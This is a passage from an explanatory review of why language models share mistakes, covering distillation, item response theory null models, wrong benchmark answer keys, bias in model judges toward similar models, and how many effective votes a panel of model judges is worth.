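If architecture doesn't explain most shared mistakes, overlap in training text is an obvious candidate, since developers draw heavily on the public web. To test this properly, researchers would have to vary the overlap and keep everything else the same. Bommasani and colleagues did this with simpler systems than today's chatbots and found that shared training data made failures coincide more. For large language models, the explanation remains mostly an inference, as it is in Fukui's study.

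The experiment by Michaelov and colleagues is only indirect evidence. Training on identical text was enough to give three architectures similar predictions, but there is no figure comparable to the 0.93 for models trained on different text. Their larger transformers, trained on another collection, the Pile, went through the same stages, matching the frequencies of single words first and then those of longer and longer phrases. The choice of text therefore seems to matter little for these basic regularities, though it could matter much more for facts.

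In Goel and colleagues' Mamba comparison, CAPA between base models from different developers was only 0.01 to 0.04, even though overlapping web text should already have affected these models during pretraining. Low confidence may partly explain these values, but they still give some reason to doubt that pretraining text alone makes models' answers very similar.

### Training on other models' outputs

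Developers can also train a model on answers written by another model, which is called distillation. If two companies distill from the same model, both of their models may learn its mistakes. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs of models from the same developer partly to avoid this effect, but that doesn't exclude cases where companies train on answers from each other's models or from a third company's.

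Another experiment by Goel and colleagues shows that such copying can happen. They fine-tuned small teacher models, with 1 to 3 billion weights, on correct answers to 15 language tasks. They then used the teachers to label new questions and trained larger student models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on those labels. Every question had two options, so a student that was wrong where its teacher was wrong made the same mistake.

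The most informative questions are those that the larger model answered correctly when it was trained on true labels instead of the teacher's. On test questions of this kind, students were right about 97% of the time when the teacher was right and 72% of the time when it was wrong, repeating its mistake in the other 28%. They repeated 44% of the teacher's mistakes on questions whose wrong labels they had seen in training.

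Copying probably explains only part of this agreement. Questions that a teacher gets wrong are probably harder for the student too, and about 10% of a model's answers changed just from training on a different half of the data. But the students learned at least some mistakes that better labels would have prevented. It is unknown how much this contributes to the agreement between commercial models, because developers rarely disclose how much of their training data came from other models.

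### Similar post-training

Goel and colleagues suggest that developers use similar instruction datasets, but this is a conjecture because they didn't compare the datasets. Instruction tuning, which is part of post-training, could also raise CAPA by making models more confident in answers they would have chosen anyway. To separate these explanations, someone would have to fine-tune the same base models on similar and on different instructions, then compare the answers they choose without using the probabilities.

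Tieman and Markou offer some indirect evidence by measuring how similarly two models write. They had 38 models respond to 100 open-ended prompts and compared the responses with a file-compression program. If two texts have patterns in common, the program can store them together in less space than it would need to store them separately. Suppose each text takes up 500 bytes after compression and both together take up 800. The second text adds 300 bytes, so the distance between them is 300/500, or 0.6. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of this distance that they could predict from the lengths of the responses and the characters in them.

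Pairs of models that differed more in how they wrote shared fewer wrong answers, even after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The average rank correlation between differences in writing and shared wrong answers was −0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to −0.12. It was negative on all ten sets of benchmark questions but explains only about 5% of the remaining variation. Differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared mistakes once Tieman and Markou controlled for differences in writing. Post-training may be part of the reason, because it strongly shapes how a chatbot writes, but Tieman and Markou point out that their measure of writing differences also picks up effects of the weights, the prompt and the way a model samples its words.

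### Converging representations

A more general explanation is that good models become alike because they all learn to describe the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: the internal representations of separately trained networks converge as the networks grow. If this is right, shared mistakes might be a side effect of models getting better, whatever their architecture.

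In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) found that 67 models from many developers distributed attention across a text in largely similar ways. They measured the total attention each token in a document received from a model, then compared this profile with the average of the other models. The mean rank correlation was 0.87 when the profiles came from the same document and 0.02 when they came from different ones.

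Mamba and RWKV have no attention to measure, so Maiorca and colleagues estimated how much a small change to each token would affect the predictions that follow. These profiles matched the transformers' attention about as well as a transformer's own profile, estimated the same way, did. So networks with quite different designs rely on much the same words.

The internal similarity that Maiorca and colleagues observed could be a consequence of similar predictions rather than a cause of shared mistakes. They prove that if two models respond smoothly to small changes in the text and make nearly the same predictions, each token must have a similar influence in both.

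Gabriel and colleagues tested whether questions that a single model, Pythia, represents similarly tend to be either both answered correctly or both answered incorrectly. They did when arithmetic and factual questions were combined, but Pythia had missed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly, so a difference between its representations of arithmetic and facts would have been enough to produce this pattern. Among the factual questions alone, the connection was not distinguishable from chance. That group had only three wrong answers, and a second test of 40 factual questions had only five, so the tests could easily have missed a real connection.

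## Could shared errors come from the questions and not from the models?

Two models can fail on the same questions simply because some questions are hard. In the earlier example, model A got 80 of 100 questions right, model B got 70, and both were wrong on 15, which gave an error correlation of 0.49. Suppose that 60 of those questions are so easy that neither model misses any of them. On the other 40, A is wrong half the time and B three-quarters of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A then misses 20 questions, B misses 30, and both miss 40 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 15. These are the same counts as before, so differences in difficulty between the questions would account for the whole correlation.

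Jo and colleagues turn this point into a general objection. The earlier studies corrected for the models' accuracy, but their null models treat all questions as equally hard and all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. If neither assumption holds, even independent models will seem to agree too much. Nikhil Garg, one of Jo's two co-authors, also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, who had already conceded that some questions are harder than others and that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are "closer" to correct.

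### Item response theory

To include item difficulty in the null model, Jo and colleagues use item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyze tests that people take. In its simplest form, the probability that model *j* gets question *i* right is

Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ).

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, and a higher *b*ᵢ means an easier question. The discrimination, *a*ᵢ, is how strongly success on the question depends on ability. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%.

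A model with an ability of 1 therefore has an 84% chance of answering correctly when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and a 16% chance when *a* = 1 and *b* = −2. If *a* is negative, models with higher ability are less likely to answer correctly, which can happen when a question is misleading or its answer key is wrong.

A program estimates all these numbers from one large table that shows which models got which questions right. If most models missed a question, the program rates it as hard.

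Jo and colleagues then score each result as 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and subtract the predicted probability to get a residual. They subtract each model's average residual and then correlate the residuals of every pair of models across all the questions. They treat this correlation as the excess agreement.

Suppose two models both miss a question that each had an 84% chance of answering correctly. Their residuals are both −0.84, and the product, 0.71, adds a good deal to the correlation. If each had only a 16% chance, the product is 0.03, so a shared failure on a question that nearly all models miss adds little to it.

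### What happens when difficulty is included

Jo and colleagues used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, with 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. They compared four measures of excess agreement. Two came from earlier work: the both-wrong agreement rate, adjusted for chance, and CAPA without probabilities. The other two used item response theory, one with the same difficulty for every item and one with difficulty that could vary between items.

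Because the earlier measures depend on which option a model chooses, Jo and colleagues treated each question-option pair as a separate item, which gives 56,168 items on HELM. For the question of how many numbers there are from 25 to 100, a model passes the item for 76, the right answer, by choosing it, and passes the items for 75, 22 and 23 by not choosing them. A model that answers 75 fails the items for 75 and 76 and passes the other two.

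The three measures that did not account for question difficulty all showed substantial excess agreement. Once difficulty could vary between questions, the correlations shrank considerably, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The results were similar when Jo and colleagues scored each whole question only as right or wrong.

This is a serious problem for any claim about how much models agree in general. It is less serious for comparisons between pairs of models, because the order of the pairs, from most to least correlated, stayed fairly stable. Findings about the effects of a shared developer or base model may well still hold.

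However, the small average correlation is partly a consequence of the method. The program sets each item's difficulty to match the share of models that passed it, so the positive and negative residuals roughly cancel out. If the residuals of *m* equally variable models cancel out on every item, the average correlation between two models has to be −1/(*m* − 1), which is −0.014 for 72 models. The residuals in the fit by Jo and colleagues don't cancel exactly, but they come close enough that the average should be near zero even if all 72 models had learned the same false beliefs. The method can therefore show that some pairs agree more than others, but not detect excess agreement shared by all the models.

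### The choice of models matters too

Ten identical copies of one model are the extreme case. On every question, either all ten are right or all ten are wrong. The fit will therefore rate every question as extremely easy or extremely hard and predict the results almost perfectly. The copies will look independent because there will be almost no residuals left to correlate.

When Jo and colleagues fitted the null model to only OpenAI's models on HELM, the residual correlations looked like noise, although these models probably share much of their design and training data. They then added other developers' models step by step and repeated the fit each time. The residual correlations among the OpenAI models rose, even though those models' answers had not changed.

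Including other developers' models changes the result because they sometimes correctly answer questions that all of OpenAI's models miss. Such a question then looks only moderately hard instead of impossible, which makes it more surprising that every OpenAI model missed it. In the fit to OpenAI's models alone, many questions were estimated to be very easy or very hard. The estimates were less extreme when the fit included more models.

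Jo and colleagues found the same pattern with much simpler programs that use demographic data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Several random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, seemed uncorrelated when compared only with each other. The random forests' correlations rose as Jo and colleagues added logistic regressions and small neural networks.

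Finally, Jo and colleagues added 25 artificial models, each of which was right at random with its own fixed probability, about 70% on average. Every case is equally hard for such a model, so the estimated difficulties moved closer together and the correlations among the random forests rose again. They included the artificial models as an illustration, but the result also means that someone who wanted to report more monoculture could add models that guess.

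Jo and colleagues recommend using varied models and questions, and they prove that variety makes the estimates more stable. But stable estimates can still be wrong. If every available model learned from the same parts of the web, adding more of them won't reveal which questions would be easy for a model that learned from other text.

### A null model can explain anything

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough null model can explain any pattern of agreement without any dependence between the language models. They assign each language model a success probability on each question, which is 1 if the model got the question right and 0 if it didn't. These probabilities predict every result perfectly, so once they are known, one model's result contains no further information about another's.

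Nobody would seriously propose this null model, because it treats the results themselves as properties of the questions. But there are many null models between this one and one that ignores difficulty. Some give ability several dimensions, for example one for mathematics and one for reading comprehension. When Jo and colleagues raised the number of dimensions from 1 to 64, the average size of the residual correlations fell toward zero on both leaderboards. HELM has 72 models, so 64 dimensions is almost one per model, and it would be surprising if much correlation remained.

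A low residual correlation therefore doesn't prove that models are independent, and a high one may only mean that the null model is too simple to rule out other explanations for monoculture. Researchers have to justify their null model on other grounds. Some compare language models with people instead, but Jo and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide which people to use and how varied their answers ought to be.

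### What remains on the two leaderboards

To see what structure was left, Jo and colleagues fitted a version with two dimensions of ability. On HELM, the models fell more or less along a single line that followed their overall accuracy, with little other structure. Jo and colleagues leave open whether the models are independent once difficulty is taken into account, or so alike that the difficulty estimates have absorbed what they have in common.

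They suggest that HELM's models are mostly proprietary and probably trained in similar ways. That is possible, but HELM includes models from 15 companies with a wide range of accuracies. It also excludes hobbyists' adaptations, so the lack of clusters may only mean that it contains few near-duplicates.

The Hugging Face models formed distinct clusters that had little to do with accuracy. Jo and colleagues checked whether the clusters reflected specialization, such as in mathematics, and found no sign of this in the models' scores on different types of question. The clusters seemed to follow the models' origins, such as a shared contributor or development method.

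We would expect this on a leaderboard full of models adapted from Qwen and Llama. Difficulty can't easily explain it, because a hard question should be hard for all models, not just for those that one person uploaded. The evidence that models with a common origin make similar mistakes is therefore much more reliable than the evidence that all models do.

### When is a tempting answer a property of the question?

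The main reply to Jo and colleagues is that item difficulty may include the effect people worry about, which is models making the same mistakes because of their training data. Suppose many websites give the same wrong date for a battle, and every developer trains on those websites. All the models then choose the wrong date. In the fit, this counts as a hard question with a tempting wrong option, so almost no excess agreement remains, even though the training data caused all the models to make the same mistake.

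Other questions have a wrong answer that would tempt anyone. In the counting question, 75 is an easy slip for people and models, whatever they have learned from. The answers alone don't distinguish this case from the wrong date, because in each case most models choose the same wrong option.

If someone uses B to check A's answers, B confirms the mistake whatever its cause, but the cause matters to anyone looking for a better checker. A model trained on different text might give the right date if the error came from the training text, but it could make the same mistake if the question caused the error.

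Tempting options might also explain why accurate models agree more. In the counting question, a weak model that guesses is equally likely to choose 75, 22 or 23 when it is wrong, so two weak models that both miss the question will match a third of the time. A stronger model can rule out 22 and 23 because they are far too small, so if it is wrong, it will answer 75. The both-wrong agreement rate among strong models is therefore 100%, even if they make their mistakes independently.

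In this example, the strong models share only the ability to rule out bad options. Kim and colleagues mention essentially this possibility, but neither their measure nor CAPA corrects for it. The option-by-option fit roughly does, because it lets the chance of avoiding 22 or 23 rise with ability. But it would also hide a falsehood that only strong models have learned well enough to repeat. It isn't known how much of the accuracy effect comes from ruling out options.

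### Goel and colleagues' check

Goel and colleagues tested whether question difficulty could explain why agreement rises with accuracy. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of their 130 models that got it right, grouped the questions by difficulty, and calculated the average CAPA within each group.

Stronger models miss fewer easy questions, so more of their mistakes are on hard ones. If models agree much more on hard questions, this shift alone could make strong models look more alike. In the test, CAPA was about the same at every level of difficulty and rose only slightly for the hardest questions. Goel and colleagues conclude that difficulty is not a significant confounder of the trend.

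This result and Jo and colleagues' can both hold, despite the apparent conflict, because Goel and colleagues tested the trend, whereas Jo and colleagues' result is mainly about the overall level of agreement. Suppose that on every question, easy or hard, one wrong option attracts about three-quarters of the wrong answers. As in the earlier example with A and B, independent models would then match about 60% of the time when both are wrong, which is also HELM's average. Agreement would be high at every level of hardness, as it must be for both results to hold, and all of the excess would come from the questions.

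The check is also incomplete because it defines hardness by how many models miss a question and ignores how their wrong answers are distributed. Goel and colleagues also averaged CAPA over models of all levels of accuracy. Strong models may agree more than weak ones because they rule out bad options. If this happened equally at every level of hardness, the average would still be flat. A stronger test would measure how agreement changes with model accuracy within each level of hardness, then repeat the analysis after excluding options that hardly any strong model chooses.

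Goel and colleagues have good evidence against the simplest explanation, that strong models agree more only because the questions they still get wrong are the hard ones. But they haven't ruled out that the questions contribute to the trend.

### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys also create agreement, because two models that both answer correctly are marked as making the same mistake. The effect is easy to calculate for a test with four options if the models' answers are independent, each model spreads its real mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, and mis-keyed questions are no harder than the others.

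| Both-wrong agreement rate between independent models | 60% true accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong keys | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2% of keys wrong | 35% | 38% | 46% | 68% |
| 5% of keys wrong | 37% | 43% | 55% | 78% |

The 78% comes from a case where 500 of 10,000 questions have a wrong answer key and two models each have 90% true accuracy. Both models miss about 95 of the 9,500 correctly keyed questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 32 of those. On the 500 mis-keyed questions, both models' answers differ from the key about 467 times, and they give the same answer on 406 of these, nearly always the right one. In total, both models are marked wrong on 562 questions and give the same answer on 438 of them, or 78%.

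If the models' true accuracy is 60%, they both miss about 1,520 of the correctly keyed questions, so the questions with wrong keys have much less influence. A few wrong keys can therefore make it seem that better models make more similar errors.

### How many keys are wrong?

Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty, but that figure includes faults other than wrong answer keys. In virology, the worst subject, 33 of the 100 questions they checked had a wrong key, 14 were unclear and 4 had several right answers. If wrong keys made up the same proportion of faults across MMLU, they would affect nearly 4% of its questions. The true figure may well be lower, because wrong keys were especially common in virology.

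In virology, ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all the questions, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without faults. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on the full set and 93% on the questions without faults, so roughly nine in ten of its recorded errors were on faulty questions. A study of error agreement in virology would therefore mostly have measured the faults in the test.

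These figures make it possible to estimate how much of the accuracy effect on HELM could come from wrong keys. Suppose that two models with 70% true accuracy have a both-wrong agreement rate of 60%, the HELM average, and that their agreement on properly keyed questions doesn't depend on accuracy. If both models improve to 80%, roughly one standard deviation, wrong keys alone raise the rate by

- 4 points if 2% of the keys are wrong,
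- 6 points if 4% are wrong,
- 8 points if all of the faulty questions, about 6.5%, behave as if their keys were wrong.

Kim and colleagues' regression gives an increase of about 13.5 points for a step of this size, so wrong answer keys could plausibly explain between a third and a half of the accuracy effect on HELM, but probably not all of it. Their influence grows quickly as models become more accurate. If 4% of keys are wrong, they affect about a quarter of the questions that two models with 70% true accuracy both miss, and about four-fifths if both models have 90% true accuracy.

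Memorization may make the effect smaller. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that some models scored as well or better on faulty questions than on sound ones. They suggest that these models may have seen the test, including its wrong answers, during training. A model that repeats one of those wrong answers gets a point, so its answer isn't counted as an error.

There seems to be no published estimate of how many answer keys in MMLU-Pro are wrong. Gema and colleagues report that it still contains some of MMLU's errors. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025) describes a search for remaining errors among MMLU-Pro's computer science questions, but doesn't give an error rate for the whole benchmark.

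Even a high rate of wrong answer keys would explain little of the accuracy effect on Hugging Face, however. The models there have an average accuracy of about 46%, so two of them both give the right answer to a mis-keyed question only about a fifth of the time. If 10% of the keys were wrong, an improvement of one standard deviation in both models would raise their agreement by about 1 point, whereas the regression gives an increase of 5 points. Wrong keys are also a poor explanation for the trend that Goel and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, at least for models of about this accuracy. Tempting options could still explain that trend.

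### Finding wrong keys with models

It is still hard to tell a wrong answer key from a mistake that most models share. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones do. They collected the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench and GPQA Diamond, which other studies of error agreement have used. For each question, they fitted one curve on which a perfect model always matches the key and another on which it never does, and they flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

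This flagged 874 of 19,164 items, or 4.6%. Land and Bikel checked the labels and found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. They also found that later benchmarks had copied wrong answer keys from MMLU-Pro, so the same faulty question can inflate error agreement in several studies.

But GPT-5.4 decided whether each label was right by combining the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a false belief, they will disagree with a correct label more often than weak models do, and the models that check the label may well reject it too. Land and Bikel's method would then count a shared error as a wrong label. They note that this pattern of disagreement can also come from a question that is ambiguous or too hard for even the best models.

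The same problem affects an audit of medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026). Twelve models all missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the answer keys without seeing what the other models had answered. On 59 of the 94 questions, it judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous, or considered another option equally good. On 45 of them, its own answer matched the one most of the models had chosen.

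If the reviewer is right, nearly two-thirds of these apparent shared errors come from questionable answer keys. The other 35 are more likely to be real shared mistakes, because the reviewer, also a language model, judged the key correct even though most of the twelve models had agreed on a different answer. The number of real shared mistakes could be higher, since the reviewer may share some of the models' errors and so wrongly flag correct keys. The flagged questions are available for doctors to review, and their judgment would be better evidence than another model's.

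## How much does a second model's opinion add?

An answer is more likely to be right when a second model agrees with it, but the improvement is smaller than it would be if the models' mistakes were unrelated. Models A and B from the earlier example get 80 and 70 questions right out of 100. They give the same answer on 74 questions and are both right on 65 of those, so their shared answers are right 88% of the time, compared with 80% for A alone. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 58 questions and both be right on 56, so their shared answers would be right 97% of the time.

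### Models that grade other models

On HELM, Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from a developer as the judge, marked other models' answers against its answers, and compared the resulting scores with those models' true accuracies. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and to underrate more accurate ones.

For example, with A as the judge, B gets credit for the 65 questions both get right and the 9 on which they make the same mistake, but not for the 5 that only B gets right. B's score is 74% instead of 70%. With B as the judge, A also scores 74%, which is 6 points too low, because A loses credit for the 15 questions that only it gets right and gains credit for the 9 shared mistakes. A perfect model would score only 80% with A as the judge.

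With this way of scoring, a judge overrates another model only if they make the same mistake more often than the other model is right where the judge is wrong. If A's and B's mistakes were unrelated, A would give B a score of 58%, which is 12 points too low. The most extreme case of overrating on HELM would be Google's text-unicorn judging Writer's Palmyra-X-v3. It would give Palmyra more than 99%, although Palmyra's true accuracy is 78%.

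Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known correct answers. In their study, however, the judges only compare one chosen option with another. A judge in real use reads the whole answer, and a good explanation might lead it to accept an answer it would not have chosen itself.

Goel and colleagues selected 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without the options. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. Nine open models then judged whether the written answers were right, without seeing the answer key. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA (similarity corrected for accuracy) with each judge.

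Models more similar to the judge got higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, but on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Accuracy explains part of that 0.84 correlation, because good models deserve higher scores and also tend to be more similar to a good judge. Goel and colleagues therefore removed whatever accuracy predicts from both the scores and the similarities, then correlated what was left. These partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for all nine judges. The five judges with up to 27 billion weights had values of 0.60 to 0.65, and the four larger ones had 0.35 to 0.45. Better judges thus seem less biased toward similar models,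 but the bias doesn't disappear.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes can produce the same result without any such preference. A judge that miscounts the numbers from 25 to 100 as 75 will mark that answer right whichever model gives it. A preference for a familiar style could also play a part, and the study doesn't separate the two. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores. Showing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

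In either case, leaderboards can't solve the problem just by excluding the judge from the ranking. Its close relatives would still have an advantage.

Judges may also share the mistakes they are most confident about. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how three language models and Jev Noul, a decision model, grade medical answers from HealthBench. Jev made 92 errors, and the language models repeated them in 56% of their verdicts on those items, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. On 12 errors that Jev made with high confidence, the language models repeated the mistake in 32 of 36 verdicts. Some of these 12 may be faulty labels, since a wrong label would also make four good judges look confidently wrong together. If they are real mistakes, a second opinion helps least when the first model is highly confident.

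### Learning from a weaker model

Overlapping mistakes also matter when one model trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a large student model learns from a smaller supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves, and found that the student often outperforms its supervisor. Goel and colleagues used the same method, with four supervisors, three students and 15 tasks, in the experiment that showed students copying their supervisors' mistakes.

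| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Share of questions that either the supervisor or the correctly trained student gets right | 89.2% |

Students gained more on tasks where their answers had been less similar to the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this is expected, because a supervisor that is far more accurate than the student can improve the student more, and its answers also differ more from the student's. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explains only about an eighth of the remaining variation in gain. A negative correlation still makes sense, because a supervisor can't add knowledge the student already has.

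Weak-to-strong gains are usually explained by the labels bringing out knowledge the student already has. To test whether the student also learns anything new from the supervisor, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor got right but the student got wrong even after training on correct labels. Students trained on the supervisor's labels instead answered 42% of these correctly, so they had probably learned something new. Some of the 42% may be luck, because a model's answers to borderline questions can change from one training run to the next.

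### Two models checking the same claims

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies a simple check in which two models separately decide whether a claim is true. If both accept a false claim, the user gets no warning. The paper's "rate of false agreement" is the share of false claims that both models accept.

Suppose that the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims. If their errors are unrelated, both accept *p*₁*p*₂ of them. Any excess over this is the covariance of the errors, which equals their correlation *ρ* times the two standard deviations. An error that occurs with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so

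false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

This is the earlier formula for error correlation, solved for the share of cases in which both models are wrong. That share can't be larger than the lower of the two error rates. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are unrelated, and in 5% at most. Disagreement with the weaker model reveals 90% of the better model's mistakes when the share is 0.5%, and none when it is 5%. A correlation of 0.3 gives a share of about 2.5%, so disagreement reveals about half.

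Gorbett and colleagues applied this to 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion weights, on five sets of claims. They used the models' own yes-or-no answers and two probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and the other probe is a logistic regression.

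| | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation with both probes but hardly changed false agreement. One reason is that the correlation affects only the second term of the formula, which accounts for about half of false agreement here. The models were wrong roughly 20% of the time. If two models are each wrong 21% of the time, *p*₁*p*₂ is 4.4%, and lowering the correlation by 0.1 reduces false agreement by only 0.1 × 0.21 × 0.79, or 1.7 percentage points.

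The choice of models also affects the result. Two of the five families contain only one model each, so those models appear only in pairs from different families. They are less accurate than average, which raises false agreement for those pairs. Without them, false agreement with the logistic probe is 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With the mass-mean probe, it is still lower for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (9.8%), but when Gorbett and colleagues compare only models of similar size, this difference can no longer be distinguished from chance.

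False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across model pairs and datasets, so a buyer learns very little from knowing that two models belong to different families. This fits the HELM results, where sharing a developer had a small effect.

Independence should matter more for better models, however, because *p*₁*p*₂ shrinks faster than the second term as errors become rarer. With a correlation of 0.3, the second term makes up 55% of false agreement if each model is wrong 20% of the time, but 85% if each is wrong 5% of the time. The same drop in correlation would therefore remove a larger share of false agreement among very accurate models.

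Making each checker more accurate was the more reliable way to reduce false agreement in this study. False agreement was 9.1% with the mass-mean probe, compared with 13.3% for the models' own answers (after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes). The *p*₁*p*₂ term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

On average, the less accurate probe in a pair disagreed with the better one on about 40% of the better one's mistakes. That makes it a useful check, but it leaves most of the mistakes unflagged.

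Users can find some of the remaining shared mistakes without an answer key by also asking about the opposite claim. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is greater than 72, they share at least one mistake. This method caught 30% to 78% of the false agreements in the models' own answers, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

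Users who can recheck only a tenth of the claims that both probes accept can find more errors by choosing those on which the less certain probe is least sure. About 23% of these were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both probes accepted.

All of these results come from quick judgments of ready-made claims. Six of the models can reason before they answer, but Gorbett and colleagues turned this off. They also didn't test models on claims written by another model, and they point out that errors may be more correlated on such claims.

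### Nine judges, about two votes

A larger panel of judges could in principle outvote individual mistakes. Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven model families, whose errors had a mean correlation of 0.39. He expressed the overlap in their errors as an effective number of votes, using a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so 1,000 interviews that include several members of each household contain less information than 1,000 interviews in separate households.

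The formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose that *k* judges have errors with the same variance *σ*², and that every pair has the same error correlation *φ*. Their average error then has a variance of

*σ*² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) / *k*.

For *n* independent judges, the variance would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

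For Kohli's panel, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. As a panel with this correlation grows, the number approaches 1/*φ*, so it can't exceed about 2.6.

| Judges | *φ* = 0 | *φ* = 0.2 | *φ* = 0.39 | *φ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Kohli's panel decided by majority vote and was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The average judge was right on 67.5%, so voting was better than picking a judge at random. But the best judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8% alone. On three other sets of questions, the panel scored 2.5 to 6.5 points below its best member, though identifying the best judge requires an answer key.

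Changing how the votes were counted hardly helped. Kohli tried giving accurate judges more weight, and also tried a standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges on any of the four sets of questions. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, raising the mean correlation to 0.46 and lowering the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

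Choosing judges from different families did not help much either. The average correlation was only about 0.05 higher within families than between them, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong label. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel was right on 90.9% of these items and on only 63.1% of the others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of these and disagreed on the other 22, where the disagreement would have given a user some warning.

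A panel can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues calculated that the ten judges in their main panel were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. They drew repeated samples of 100 pairs of responses and tested each sample for a significant preference. They found one in 79% of the samples when they counted every vote as separate evidence, and in 52% when they counted each pair of responses only once.

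*JuryProbe* (2026) proposes measuring how often a panel's judges accept the same false claims and checking the panel's riskier approvals against evidence, instead of adding judges.

### Do hard questions reduce the number of votes?

The effective number depends on error correlation, so Jo and colleagues' objection about hard questions applies to it as well.

Kohli used questions that had each been labelled by 100 people, and treated their disagreement as a sign of difficulty. When he shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the mean correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. He concludes that difficulty explains little of the overlap. But a sentence can be clear to people and still mislead most models, and this test would attribute the resulting shared errors to dependence between judges rather than to difficulty.

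Kohli's comparison with people shows the same problem. Ten human labels for each item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. Kohli drew these labels at random and independently from all the labels for the item, so the loss comes entirely from differences between the items. An effective number below the size of the panel therefore doesn't prove that the judges share blind spots. Even so, the result for models is more worrying, because nine of them were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 votes on the same datasets.

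### Why the effective number doesn't predict the vote

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that Kish's formula describes the effect of averaging standardized errors and doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote. *SynthAVE* (2026) calculates only about 2.6 effective votes for a panel of 21 judge configurations that check product data for online shops, not many more than for Kohli's panel. Yet the *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than any of its members.

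One reason for such differences is that judges aren't equally good. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Their majority vote is right 87% of the time, so the best judge would do better alone.

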